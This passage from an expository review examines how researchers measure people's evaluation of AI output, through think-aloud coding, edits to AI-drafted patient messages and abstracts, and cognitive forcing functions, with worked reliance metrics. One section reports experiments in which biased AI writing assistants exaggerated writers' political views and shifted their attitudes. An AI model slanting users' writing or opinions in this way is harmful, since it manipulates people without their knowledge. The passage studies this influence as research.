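Taken alone, the participant's mention of the region fits three codes, so the coder has to use what comes before and after it to decide what she was doing.

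| Code | What she was doing | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | Reading the AI's second figure aloud | She goes straight on to the AI's next sentence |
| Check | Comparing the two falls to see whether the town did any better | "So what did the lower limit add?" |
| Rationalisation | Treating the regional fall as support for a conclusion she had already accepted | "I knew it would work, and it's working everywhere" |

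This transcript fits restatement best, because the reader's last sentence repeats the AI's conclusion. But under a codebook that counts every mention of evidence as a check, it would be coded as containing one. A stricter codebook might count a check only when a reader compares two things aloud and says what follows. That would rule out this transcript, but it would also miss readers who made the comparison silently.

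Coders should also not know the verdict. If they knew that the official had wrongly accepted the argument, they might be more likely to call her remark a rationalisation, and rationalisations would then seem to predict errors. Byrd and colleagues had their raters code each response before learning the person's final answer, though people often say their answer while thinking aloud.

To find out whether a codebook is clear, researchers have two people apply it independently and compare the results. The percentage of matching codes can be misleading when one code is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

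κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each mark five of 100 remarks as checks, but only one remark is on both lists. They agree on 92 remarks, including 91 that they both left unmarked. Two people who each marked five remarks at random would agree on 90.5 on average, so kappa is only 0.16. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) also reports high agreement with a low kappa, for a language model that coded transcripts from mathematics education. In one condition, the model matched the human consensus 93% of the time, with a kappa of 0.20.

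### Coding by language model

Coding takes so long that most think-aloud studies are small. Two members of Wurgaft and colleagues' team took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes to code 50 recordings of people thinking aloud as they played the Game of 24. At that pace, all 4,947 usable recordings would have taken 816 hours. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded them in under two hours for $74.

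Speech-recognition software transcribed each recording, and the model turned the transcript into a diagram of the arithmetic steps the player had considered. A program checked the diagram for errors, such as a wrong sum, and sent it back for correction up to five times. The researchers measured agreement by how much one coder's diagram would have to change to match another's. All seven models they tried agreed with the two human coders less than the humans agreed with each other, although the scores overlapped considerably. Those models are now old, and current ones may do better.

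The Game of 24 is an easy case, however, because "eight times three" has one meaning and a program can check the result. The official's remark about the region is harder because it could have three meanings. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) suggests that models can also apply looser categories, although it concerns chat transcripts, not spoken thoughts. Six models coded the trajectory of 198 conversations and agreed with the author at kappas of 0.84 to 0.91.

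Agreement among human coders in the same project was only 0.46 until someone ruled on their disagreements, which raised it to 0.79. Three further models were given the codebook and predicted which of its 17 codes two readers would apply in the same way, but their ranking did not clearly match the humans' actual agreement (correlation 0.28, p = 0.29). People may therefore still have to find the ambiguous codes by trying them out. Even perfect agreement would not make a code correct, because a person and a model could both call the official's remark a check when she was only reading aloud.

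### Right answers without reflection

Byrd and colleagues had people think aloud while taking a verbal version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, then compared what they said with whether their answers were right. Like the puzzles that Shaw and Nave used, each of the test's ten questions has a tempting wrong answer, but none needs arithmetic. In one question, people have to say what place they would be in if they passed the runner in second place in a race. Many people say first, but the answer is second.

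Researchers usually take a right answer on such a test as a sign that the person reflected, and the tempting wrong answer as a sign that she did not. To test this, Byrd and colleagues checked the recordings for whether the person reconsidered a first response and whether she gave a reason for or against any answer. Forty-seven people thought aloud in person in the first study, and 102 did so online in the second.

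| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with signs of reflection | 80.2% | 68.5% |
| Right answers without them | 19.8% | 31.5% |
| Tempting wrong answers with signs of reflection | 28.5% | 24.2% |
| Tempting wrong answers without them | 71.5% | 75.8% |

If half of a set of answers were right, someone guessing which ones from the signs of reflection alone would be correct about 76% of the time in the first study and 72% in the second. Guessing from the viewing times of Lyell and colleagues' students would be correct about 54% of the time. The tasks were very different, though, and trick questions probably favour think-alouds, because people who notice the trick tend to say so.

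The exceptions are also common. In the second study, nearly a third of the right answers came with no sign of reflection. Some of those people may have reflected silently, and others may have already known the answer. In 17% of the recordings, people mentioned having seen a question before, and those people did much better. About a quarter of the tempting wrong answers came with reflection, as when someone wondered whether "first" was a trick and then gave that answer anyway. The coding was far from exact. Raters in the first study agreed at a kappa of 0.59 on whether people reconsidered and 0.43 on whether they gave reasons, and only one researcher rated the recordings in the second study.

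After each question, participants also reported whether the tempting answer had occurred to them. Those who had considered more of the tempting answers accepted more of them, so reflection did not usually consist of thinking of the tempting answer and then rejecting it. This matters for AI advice because a person who reads a chatbot's wrong answer cannot avoid considering it.

How much a person says is a less reliable guide than what she says. Players of the Game of 24 mentioned more arithmetic steps when they failed than when they succeeded, partly because a round ended as soon as they found a solution. *University Students' Source Evaluation and Argumentation*, a small study of students writing essays from a set of good and bad sources, compared their spoken remarks with their essay scores. Students who more often mentioned the relevance of a source got lower scores for evaluating sources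 (correlation −0.90), while those who more often brought arguments together aloud got higher scores for argumentation (0.72). The significance level reported for the second correlation implies that it is based on only about 13 students. Still, the first result is plausible, because someone could remark that source after source "looks relevant" without evaluating any of them.

### Fact-checkers who read less

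Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, used think-alouds to study how ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judged websites. In the first task, participants compared articles about bullying from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members, and the American College of Pediatricians, a splinter group of a few hundred that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. In the second, they judged a site about the minimum wage that presented itself as the work of a non-partisan institute but came from a public relations firm for the restaurant industry. In the third, they had to find out who had paid for a lawsuit.

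| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splinter group's site (score out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Main organisation's site (out of 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Average time before leaving the splinter group's page | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
| Minimum-wage site (out of 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Lawsuit (out of 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Average time to find the lawsuit's funder | 128 s | 121 s | 102 s |

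The times for leaving the page exclude two historians and nine students who never left it. Sixty per cent of the students thought the splinter group's site was the more reliable of the two. The fact-checkers got full marks on both sites, so they were not simply more suspicious than everyone else.

The fact-checkers did better because they found out who ran an unfamiliar site before reading it closely, usually by opening new tabs to see what others had written about the organisation. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. One fact-checker left the splinter group's page after eight seconds, read about the group elsewhere, and returned more than a minute later. He then recognised that the article's advice against singling out any group was partly about gay pupils. He said he would never have known this from the article alone.

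Seven of the ten historians examined the references below the splinter group's article and took them as a sign that it was credible. In the lawsuit task, one historian spent nearly three minutes on the original court document, as historians learn to do, but the document did not name the funder. Some students also clicked a lot, and one spent two minutes playing with an interactive map on the minimum-wage site. Judged by minutes and clicks alone, these people would look diligent, though their work told them almost nothing about who was behind the pages. The think-aloud recordings are more informative, because many students talked about layout and headings while the fact-checkers talked about finding out who the organisation was.

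The fact-checkers were the slowest group in the lawsuit task, so speed does not explain their success. They took longer because they read through the search results before choosing one and then confirmed what they had found. One student took the funder's name from a partisan site in 34 seconds without commenting on the site's slant.

The groups were small and differed in many ways besides method, including what they already knew about news sources. People also scored higher for discovering who was behind a site, which is the purpose of lateral reading. Lateral reading would have helped less with the speed-limit argument, whose inference fails no matter who publishes it.

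### Listening to people use chatbots

Before the controlled experiment on sources, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer two factual questions and one maths problem each. People ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and in nine of the 13 where it was wrong. They were about as confident when they accepted a wrong answer (6.15 on a seven-point scale) as when they accepted a right one (5.97).

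Participants then answered the questions again with suggested follow-up messages, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. They kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases and went from wrong to right in the other three. In two of those three, ChatGPT had itself switched to the right answer. Participants' confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight, so questioning the chatbot raised their confidence more often than their accuracy.

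Over both rounds, people answered correctly 11 times despite a wrong answer from ChatGPT, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. One person at first accepted a calculation about grains of rice on a Go board, then learned from a source that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong. People checked sources 30 times in all, and after four of those checks they still agreed with a wrong answer.

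Checking a wrong answer seems to have failed about a third of the time, with four failures and seven successes. The overall rate of four failures in 30 is less informative because it includes checks of right answers, which can't end in overreliance. The numbers are tiny, and we can't tell whether checking helped without also knowing how often people avoided relying on wrong answers when they didn't check.

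The other four escapes involved no sources. People used other strategies, such as asking about the same fact repeatedly, which a click log would have classed as not checking. Contradictions often prompted people to look further. One participant noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car, questioned it for three more rounds, and reached the right answer. This kind of checking may carry over to arguments better than clicking does, because a reader can find a contradiction without leaving the text.

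Visani Scozzi and colleagues studied people with more at stake, 16 academic researchers who thought aloud for 30 minutes while using AI tools of their choice for work they had already planned. The team did not tell them beforehand that the study was about checking, because that might have prompted them to check. The researchers used seven main checking strategies, with mixed results.

| Strategy | How it worked out |
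|---|---|
| Finding a source for a claim | One person asked three times and got invented references and the same two links |
| Confirming that a cited work exists | Searches outside the tool could settle this, but some links led to missing or wrong pages |
| Judging the standing of an author or journal | People had to leave the AI tool to do it |
| Finding the claim in the source | Searching for the AI's wording often failed because the AI had paraphrased |
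| Asking the AI a narrower question | One person got a clear answer, and another gave up and turned to a paper he or she knew |
| Comparing the answer with the original request | This exposed answers that had drifted off the subject, but only after laborious reading |
| Using a second AI | One person found some common ground between two tools, and others had a second tool summarise the original paper |

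There was no answer key, so "worked" here mainly means that people got what they were looking for, which isn't the same as good judgement. When someone searched for an invented reference and could not find it anywhere, Visani Scozzi and colleagues count the strategy as failed, but the search succeeded as an evaluation of the AI's output. Conversely, one researcher discarded a paper that the AI had correctly called a study, after opening the paper's page and believing a label that wrongly called it a systematic review.

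The recordings also show why people chose not to check. Several put it off until they needed the information for their own writing. Six noticed inaccuracies and let them pass, in one case because the error made no difference to the task. One researcher confirmed a quotation and then left the next two unchecked, so the successful check made further checking less likely. In a click log, all of these people would look the same as people who had never considered checking.

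Visani Scozzi and colleagues could not observe most quick decisions not to check, because participants did not voice them. Silence in a protocol is therefore hard to interpret, since a silent reader may have recognised a sound argument at once or may have stopped evaluating. Researchers learned more from missing checks in click data, but in think-alouds they learn more from spoken checks, provided that the speaker is specific. A reader who says exactly where an argument goes wrong must have found the flaw.

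## Edits to AI drafts

People often receive AI output as a draft they can edit before sending it under their own name. Their edits can show exactly which words they thought were wrong, as a specific remark in a think-aloud can, and software can record edits without asking anyone to speak. But people also change sentences they merely dislike, and they leave some drafts alone because nothing needs changing.

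### A small repair and a large rewrite

The simplest measure is the share of drafts that people leave unedited. Edit distance measures how much people change a draft. The usual version, the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the final text. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives a normalised score from 0 (no change) to 1 (nothing kept). Researchers can also code edits by type, such as deletions, rewordings and added information.

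Suppose the official asks an AI for a paragraph about speed cameras, and it produces this:

> Every street with a speed camera had fewer collisions last year. Some of the town's streets have speed cameras. So all of the town's streets had fewer collisions last year.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises cover only streets with cameras. If the official changes "all" to "some", it does follow. Her edit takes three substitutions and one insertion in a text of about 170 characters, so the normalised edit distance is about 0.02. Suppose that she rewrites the paragraph instead:

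> Crashes fell over the past year wherever there is a speed camera. Several local roads have one, so crashes must have fallen on every local road.

She has now changed almost every word, so the edit distance is many times larger, but the inference is as bad as before. Coding edits by type would help only if the coder followed the argument. A coder who didn't could easily mistake the change from "all" to "some" for a minor rewording.

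Even the successful repair may not show that the official noticed the bad inference, because some writers soften every strong claim. A researcher could check by giving her a sound version of the paragraph, in which all of the town's streets have cameras. If she changes "all" to "some" there too, she is only being cautious.

### Physicians who edited drafts and left the errors in

Some of the best evidence on edits comes from medicine, where hospitals use AI to draft replies to patients' online messages. In 2025, Biro and colleagues published a simulation in *npj Digital Medicine* that tested whether physicians would correct such drafts. As Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes it, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors:

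- a typing error in the name of a medicine
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply about stomach viruses to the parent of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes

Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of the 20 physicians sent the faulty reply without edits. The rest edited it, but according to Epocrates, only 25% to 35% of all 20 dealt adequately with the error. Only one physician fixed all four errors.

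PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed, on average, about two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Together, the figures imply that the error survived in 40% to 50% of the faulty drafts that physicians edited, whereas it always survives in those sent unedited. As with clicks, researchers can therefore learn more from the absence of an edit than from its presence.

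Two of the errors were hard to find by reading the draft because they were omissions. A physician could edit every sentence about stomach viruses without thinking of diabetes. But at least 13 physicians also missed the wrong medicine name and the outdated vaccine advice, which were visible in the draft.

The physicians viewed the drafts favourably, and 90% said they trusted the AI's performance. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians' vigilance may have declined because most drafts were sound. However, the edit rates for faulty drafts don't show whether physicians edited selectively. If they also edited 60% of the sound drafts, an edit wouldn't show that a physician doubted a particular reply.

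### Drafts that clinicians discard

In a real clinic, a physician can also ignore the draft and write her own reply. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, compared the drafts that Stanford clinicians used with those they discarded. A language model checked the AI's replies to 1,570 patient messages for errors. It found an average of 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 in the 1,438 that they discarded.

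Clinicians apparently chose better drafts, but they seem to have avoided obvious faults more reliably than subtle ones. Used drafts were less likely to leave the patient's question partly unanswered, lack empathy, include another patient's data or greet the patient by the wrong name. A few subtler faults were slightly more common in used drafts, including failing to direct a patient to more urgent care (up 1.1 percentage points) and leaving out advice on what to do if things got worse (up 0.4 points). Chen and colleagues had expected this pattern, but with only 132 used drafts, one or two messages could produce differences this small.

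The error counts are also rough. In a sample of 100 drafts, a physician found errors in 57 and the model in 36. Their error labels matched exactly for only half of the drafts. The model also drew on clinicians' past answers to similar messages, so it may have counted some departures from their usual style as errors.

In most cases, clinicians probably discarded a draft for some reason other than an error they had spotted. The model detected errors in only 307 of the 1,570 drafts. Even if clinicians discarded all 307, at least 1,131 of the 1,438 discarded drafts (79%) had no error that it detected. The model missed many errors, so the true share of discarded drafts without errors is likely to be lower, but discarding a draft is still weak evidence that the clinician found a fault in it.

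Other hospitals have had similar experiences. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used between 12% and 20% of AI drafts in several live pilots, and 36% in one follow-up. In one pilot, only 2.6% of drafts went out with few or no edits. This figure is not comparable with the 35% to 45% in the simulation, because the simulation covered only faulty drafts and physicians had to review them, whereas clinicians in the pilot could ignore a draft.

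Discarding a draft can be quicker than fixing it. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), the family physician Tim Burdick says that someone who has to change 75% of a message may spend more effort than if she had written it from scratch. Clinicians may therefore never edit the worst drafts, so researchers who calculate edit distance only for the drafts that clinicians used leave out many of the cases in which clinicians most disagreed with the AI.

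Sometimes the content of an edit is enough to show independent judgement. Dartmouth describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote to her doctor about constant nausea. The AI's draft told her that the medicine might require some changes to her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she might be pregnant. The draft hadn't suggested pregnancy, so the physician must have thought about the patient's symptoms and not just the draft's wording. Edit distance wouldn't show this, because it only measures how many characters changed.

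### Repairs beside uncorrected faults

*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at what people fix and what they miss. Thirty novices each wrote audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind and partially sighted people what is happening on screen, for five two-minute videos. They wrote one description from scratch and edited AI drafts for the other four. Two of the drafts were poor, produced from a minimal prompt, and two were better, produced from professional guidelines and information about the video.

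Some participants fixed one fault in a draft but left another. One poor draft for a clip from the film *Tangled* called Rapunzel "the woman" throughout and didn't mention that she was hiding. A participant added that "the woman" was hiding behind a clothes hanger, but kept the vague name. Do and colleagues suggest that the draft's wording had anchored the edit.

Participants also missed errors that took very few keystrokes to fix. In an origami lesson, the draft described a 90-degree turn of the paper in the video as 45 degrees, and only one of 13 editors corrected it. The correction changes two characters, so it would barely affect the edit distance, but a blind person following the uncorrected draft would fold the paper wrongly. Participants did correct another error in the same draft, which called a horizontal fold diagonal. That error may have been easier to see.

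Neither draft description of a cooking video mentioned an on-screen instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder. Fourteen of the 16 people who wrote from scratch included the instruction in their final descriptions, as did five of the eight who edited the better draft and one of the six who edited the poor draft. Across all the videos, people made an average of 11.3 deletions per session when editing the poor drafts, compared with 1.1 for the better drafts. The numbers are tiny, but correcting a poor draft may use up attention that people would otherwise give to the video.

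The amount of editing also depended heavily on which faults the AI's draft contained. More than four-fifths of deletions removed material that repeated other parts of the description. One neuroscience video accounted for 64% of all deletions from the poor drafts. A volunteer who received the poor draft for that video would make many more edits than one who received a better draft, even if both judged their drafts equally well.

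Do and colleagues found that edit distance correlated strongly with the time people took (0.68). Their own index, which counts changes of meaning, style, timing and playback, correlated slightly more strongly (0.71). These results support edit distance as a measure of work, but not of accuracy. The researchers acknowledge this, noting that large edits can be repetitive deletions and small ones can be careful repairs.

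### Other reasons to edit or to leave a draft alone

A writer may change an AI draft because it doesn't sound like her. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people who wrote with an AI's suggestions rejected some because they disagreed with the content, and others because they wanted to keep their own voice, wanted to be original or found the suggestion disruptive. Of these reasons, only disagreement clearly involves judging whether the suggestion is right. Their reasons for accepting suggestions were also mixed. One participant treated them as "more like a default", and others accepted them because the prose was well formed.

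Professional preferences have a similar effect. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated editing work by comparing AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written themselves. Three small models with no special adaptation produced drafts in which only about 7% of the content matched the clinician's reply, and the drafts covered only 26% of what the clinician had written. For broad themes, such as giving a medical assessment or asking about symptoms, the figures were 49% and 74%. A draft can therefore include many of the right themes and still need heavy editing before it becomes the reply a particular clinician wants to send. Clinicians also differ from each other, so a good reply written by another clinician might need many edits too.

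Who people think wrote a text can also affect how they edit it. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) asked 297 people with a background in computer science to edit three research abstracts each. Some were given published abstracts, and others were given versions that GPT-4o had written from extracts of the same papers. Half of the groups were told whether a human or an AI had written the text. Reviewers then compared each edited abstract with the published original and voted on whether to accept it. Editors could earn a bonus if their abstracts were accepted.

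| Abstract | Average edit distance (characters) | Accepted by reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, source hidden | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human-written, source disclosed | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI-written, source hidden | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI-written, source disclosed | 211 | 77.3% |

Telling people that an AI had written the abstract had no detectable effect on how much they edited it (p = 0.176), but they edited less when told that a human had written it (p = 0.045), perhaps out of deference to the author. The label did not change the text, so any effect it had on editing can't reflect the quality of the abstract. Differences between individuals were much larger than the effect of any label, with the standard deviation of the edit distance ranging from 228 to 353 characters across groups.

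More editing did not reliably produce a better result either. Among the AI-written abstracts, those edited more heavily were more likely to be accepted, yet the group that edited least had the highest acceptance rate. The differences between the groups could be due to chance. Hazra and colleagues had not planted any errors, so acceptance mostly measured how well the abstract presented the research. The experiment therefore can't show whether people who edited more would have caught more mistakes.

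When the source was hidden, authors without doctorates edited the AI's abstracts less than the human ones, while those with doctorates edited the AI's more. Hazra and colleagues think that experienced writers recognise the peculiarities of AI prose and that less experienced writers mistake its fluency for quality. But a writer can recognise AI prose without finding anything false in it.

People may also edit a draft to hide that they used AI. When Hazra and colleagues ran the edited abstracts through an AI detector, it was more likely to classify the more heavily edited ones as human-written. A student who wants to avoid detection therefore has a reason to reword an argument she has never evaluated. Her edit distance would be high, and if she retyped the text instead of pasting it, checking her activity log for large pasted blocks might also reveal nothing unusual.

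Conversely, a reader who checks a sound draft and finds nothing wrong should often leave it alone, which produces the same record as sending it unread. Like a quick decision, an unedited draft may also reflect a judgement the reader made before the AI produced anything.

### Editing with a biased assistant

Even people who have worked out their own view may let an AI change how they express it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs giving their opinions on political proposals. An AI then wrote another paragraph from each person's notes, full text or rating of the proposal, and the writers were asked to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They changed only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of those edits were minor, with a median similarity of 0.96 between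 the original and edited versions (1 means identical).

Separate readers, who did not know about the AI, then judged the writers from both sets of paragraphs. On a 100-point scale, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme in the AI-assisted versions, even after the writers had edited them. Most writers had said they did not want AI to make their views seem more extreme. Yet they preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and about half the time they explained that it reflected their opinion better.

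Ignorance of the risk does not seem to explain this. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, some had to acknowledge a warning that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme before they could start editing. The warnings did not reliably increase editing or reduce the preference for the AI's text. Some writers may have accepted the distortion in exchange for clearer prose. In a further experiment, a method that roughly halved the exaggeration also made writers less likely to prefer the AI's version.

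Röttger and colleagues measured how writers appeared to others, not whether the writers' own opinions changed. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those who used an AI assistant biased towards one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as those who wrote without AI. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

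In 2026, Williams-Ceci and colleagues published two experiments in which a total of 2,582 people wrote about social issues with biased autocomplete suggestions. The issues included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey after the task, the attitudes people expressed had moved towards the AI's position, according to the study's abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*.

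If reading the suggestions is enough to move people's attitudes, edits are poor evidence of independent evaluation. A writer who rejects every suggestion has still read them and may have been thinking about the issue in the AI's terms, even though she appears to have kept the AI out of her writing. Writers also can't edit out a slant they haven't noticed, and the information scientist Mor Naaman told Science News that few people realise chatbots are pushing them to think a certain way.

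These experiments varied the assistant's bias, not how much people edited, so they don't directly test whether editing protects a writer's opinions. Comparing people who accepted many suggestions with people who accepted few wouldn't answer this either, because the two groups may have differed from the start in how strongly they held their views. A direct test would give everyone the same biased draft, require a randomly chosen half to revise it, and then compare the two halves' opinions. It would also need to repeat this with an unbiased draft. Otherwise, editing might seem protective only because it made people resist any argument the AI offered.

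## Responses to cognitive forcing functions

A writer who leaves an AI's draft unchanged may have checked it carefully or may not have read it. A designer can try to rule out the second possibility with a cognitive forcing function, an interface feature that makes her do something before she accepts the output, such as give her own answer first. These features are meant to improve judgement, but they also leave traces, such as a first answer, a change of answer, a request for advice or a written reason. Unlike a click or an edit, such a trace is often compulsory. If the official with the speed-limit argument had to type an objection before she could continue, she would type one whether or not she had any doubts.

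### From checklists to AI advice

Forcing functions come from medicine and aviation, where experts sometimes make mistakes they have the knowledge to avoid. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, explain that many diagnostic errors result from bias or from putting information together badly, not from ignorance. Medical schools can teach students about these biases, or hospitals can build a safeguard into the decision itself, such as a checklist, a diagnostic time-out (a pause to reconsider before settling on a diagnosis) or a requirement to rule out an alternative. According to the paper, studies of diagnosis suggest that these safeguards improve accuracy more than teaching does.

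A second person can confirm many of the items on a pilot's checklist, such as the position of a switch. But when readers are instructed to consider whether a conclusion follows from its premises, nobody else can see whether they have done it.

### Four designs and their traces

| Design | What the person has to do | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | Give her own answer before the AI's appears | A first answer, and any change to it |
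| Wait | Sit through a delay before the AI's answer appears | Almost none, since everyone waits equally long |
| Ask | Press a button if she wants the AI's answer | A request, or no request |
| Give a reason | State a reason, an objection or an assumption | A text or a chosen option |

Answering before seeing the AI's answer protects people from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. It is also how researchers usually measure reliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for the person's own answer before showing the AI's. Most of these experiments' findings about appropriate reliance therefore concern people who were using a forcing function. If answering first reduces overreliance, the experiments underestimate how often people accept wrong answers from an ordinary chatbot, which doesn't ask for their answer first.

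A forced wait gives the person time to form her own view, but the program can't record whether she does. The wait can help only if she has something useful to think about, so a reader who can't judge an argument after ten seconds may be no more able to after forty.

A request for advice is the only one of these traces that remains voluntary. Designers hide the advice until someone asks for it, partly because people sometimes resist unsolicited advice. The person makes the request before she sees the AI's answer, so it can't be a reaction to a fault in that answer. At most, it can show how unsure she was beforehand. A person who doesn't ask may be confident or in a hurry.

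A written reason may show exactly what a person thought was wrong. But people can make up a reason after deciding, and some forms let them pick one from a list. A related design turns the AI's explanation into questions for the reader.

### Measuring a change of answer

When people answer first, researchers can count how often they change their minds. Raees and Papangelis define two common measures, both of which use only the cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's:

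switch fraction = changes to the AI's answer / initial disagreements

accuracy after initial disagreement = correct final answers / initial disagreements

Suppose three readers answer yes-or-no questions, and each disagrees with an AI 20 times.

| Reader | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong | Switch fraction | Accuracy after initial disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
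| Discerning | 4 of 5 | 0 of 15 | 20% | 95% |
| Stubborn | 1 of 5 | 3 of 15 | 20% | 65% |
| Equally stubborn, with a better AI | 3 of 15 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 35% |

All three readers have the same switch fraction, but only the discerning reader switched for good reason. Accuracy after initial disagreement distinguishes her from the other two, but it also depends on how often the AI is right. Both stubborn readers switched a fifth of the time regardless of who was right, and one scored 30 points higher than the other only because her AI was usually wrong when it disagreed with her.

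Two further measures avoid this problem by treating the AI's right and wrong answers separately. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the AI's answer when her own was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. The discerning reader scores 80% and 100%, and both stubborn readers score 20% and 80%.

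On yes-or-no questions, these measures contain the same information as H and F for the disagreements. H is relative AI reliance, and F is one minus relative self-reliance, so

d′ = z(relative AI reliance) + z(relative self-reliance)

The d′ of roughly 0.4 calculated earlier from Berger and colleagues' pooled data is a score of this kind.

None of these measures covers cases where the person already agreed with the AI. If the official had already believed that lower limits make roads safer, her failure to notice the bad inference would not count as overreliance under any of them.

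### The founding experiment

Buçinca and colleagues showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Participants chose the ingredient to remove and its replacement from separate lists of about ten. A simulated AI suggested an answer for each choice. It was right about 75% of the meals. For the rest, it failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one, so a careful participant could find the error by comparing the AI's list of ingredients with the photograph.

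The analysis covered 199 people, who each used two randomly chosen designs, with 12 scored meals per design. Three of the designs were forcing functions. In one, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then update their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they clicked a button to see the suggestion. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and one of these included a warning when the AI's confidence was low. Another group had no AI.

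When the AI was wrong, people using the ordinary designs chose its wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those using a forcing function. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27% with a forcing function. But people with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals, so the forcing functions recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The three forcing functions did not differ detectably, so designers can't use this experiment to choose among them.

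Buçinca and colleagues do not report how often people accepted the AI's correct suggestions, but their totals imply the rate. People using a forcing function chose the right ingredient to remove for 57% of all meals, and for 27% of the meals on which the AI was wrong, which were a quarter of the total. Their rate for the other meals must have been about (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75, or 67%. The same calculation gives 72% for the ordinary designs. The table also shows the results for the complete swap, for which people had to choose both the ingredient the AI suggested removing and its first-choice replacement.

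| | Chose the AI's answer when right (H) | Chose the AI's answer when wrong (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient, ordinary designs | 72% | 64% | 0.22 | −0.47 |
| Ingredient, forcing functions | 67% | 48% | 0.49 | −0.19 |
| Complete swap, ordinary designs | 46% | 30% | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Complete swap, forcing functions | 41% | 26% | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The forcing functions seem to have improved discrimination in the choice of ingredient, as well as making people more cautious. For the complete swap, they only made people more cautious, as the delay did for the reader in the opening example, whose overreliance halved. The choice of ingredient is the more direct test because the AI made its mistakes there. But these values come from rounded averages, and people sometimes reached the AI's answer without its help, so a modest improvement in discrimination is plausible but not certain.

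Overall accuracy hardly changed. People chose the right ingredient for 56% of meals with the ordinary designs and 57% with the forcing functions. Accuracy rose 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, which added nearly five points overall, but fell five points on the rest, which subtracted nearly four. With a sufficiently accurate AI, the same gain and loss would have lowered overall accuracy.

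Buçinca and colleagues also report a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. People rated the forcing functions as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. The main evidence for the trade-off is that people who gave lower ratings for trust and liking did better when the AI was wrong. But noticing the AI's mistakes could have caused the low ratings, so this correlation doesn't establish that a design has to be unpleasant to be effective.

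In the experiment, making people answer first, wait or ask for advice changed their decisions on average. Because the experiment compared designs and not the traces people left, it doesn't show whether people who asked for advice were better at judging it than people who didn't, or whether a good first answer predicted a good response to the AI.

### People who enjoy effortful thinking

Buçinca and colleagues expected forcing functions to help people with a high need for cognition more, since such people enjoy mental effort. They split participants at the median score on a four-item questionnaire. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the share of complete swaps that people got right from 2% to 11% in the high group. In the low group, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

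The difference between the groups was smaller for the choice of ingredient. There, forcing functions raised correct choices from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group, and both increases were statistically significant. The reported tests cover each group separately, so a clear effect in one group and an unclear effect in the other don't establish that the two effects differ.

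Signal detection analysis gives the hypothesis somewhat more support. In the high group, d′ for the choice of ingredient, calculated as before, was 0.31 with the ordinary designs and 0.70 with the forcing functions. In the low group, it was 0.18 and 0.33. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that people who enjoy thinking used the interruption to judge the advice better, while the others gained less.

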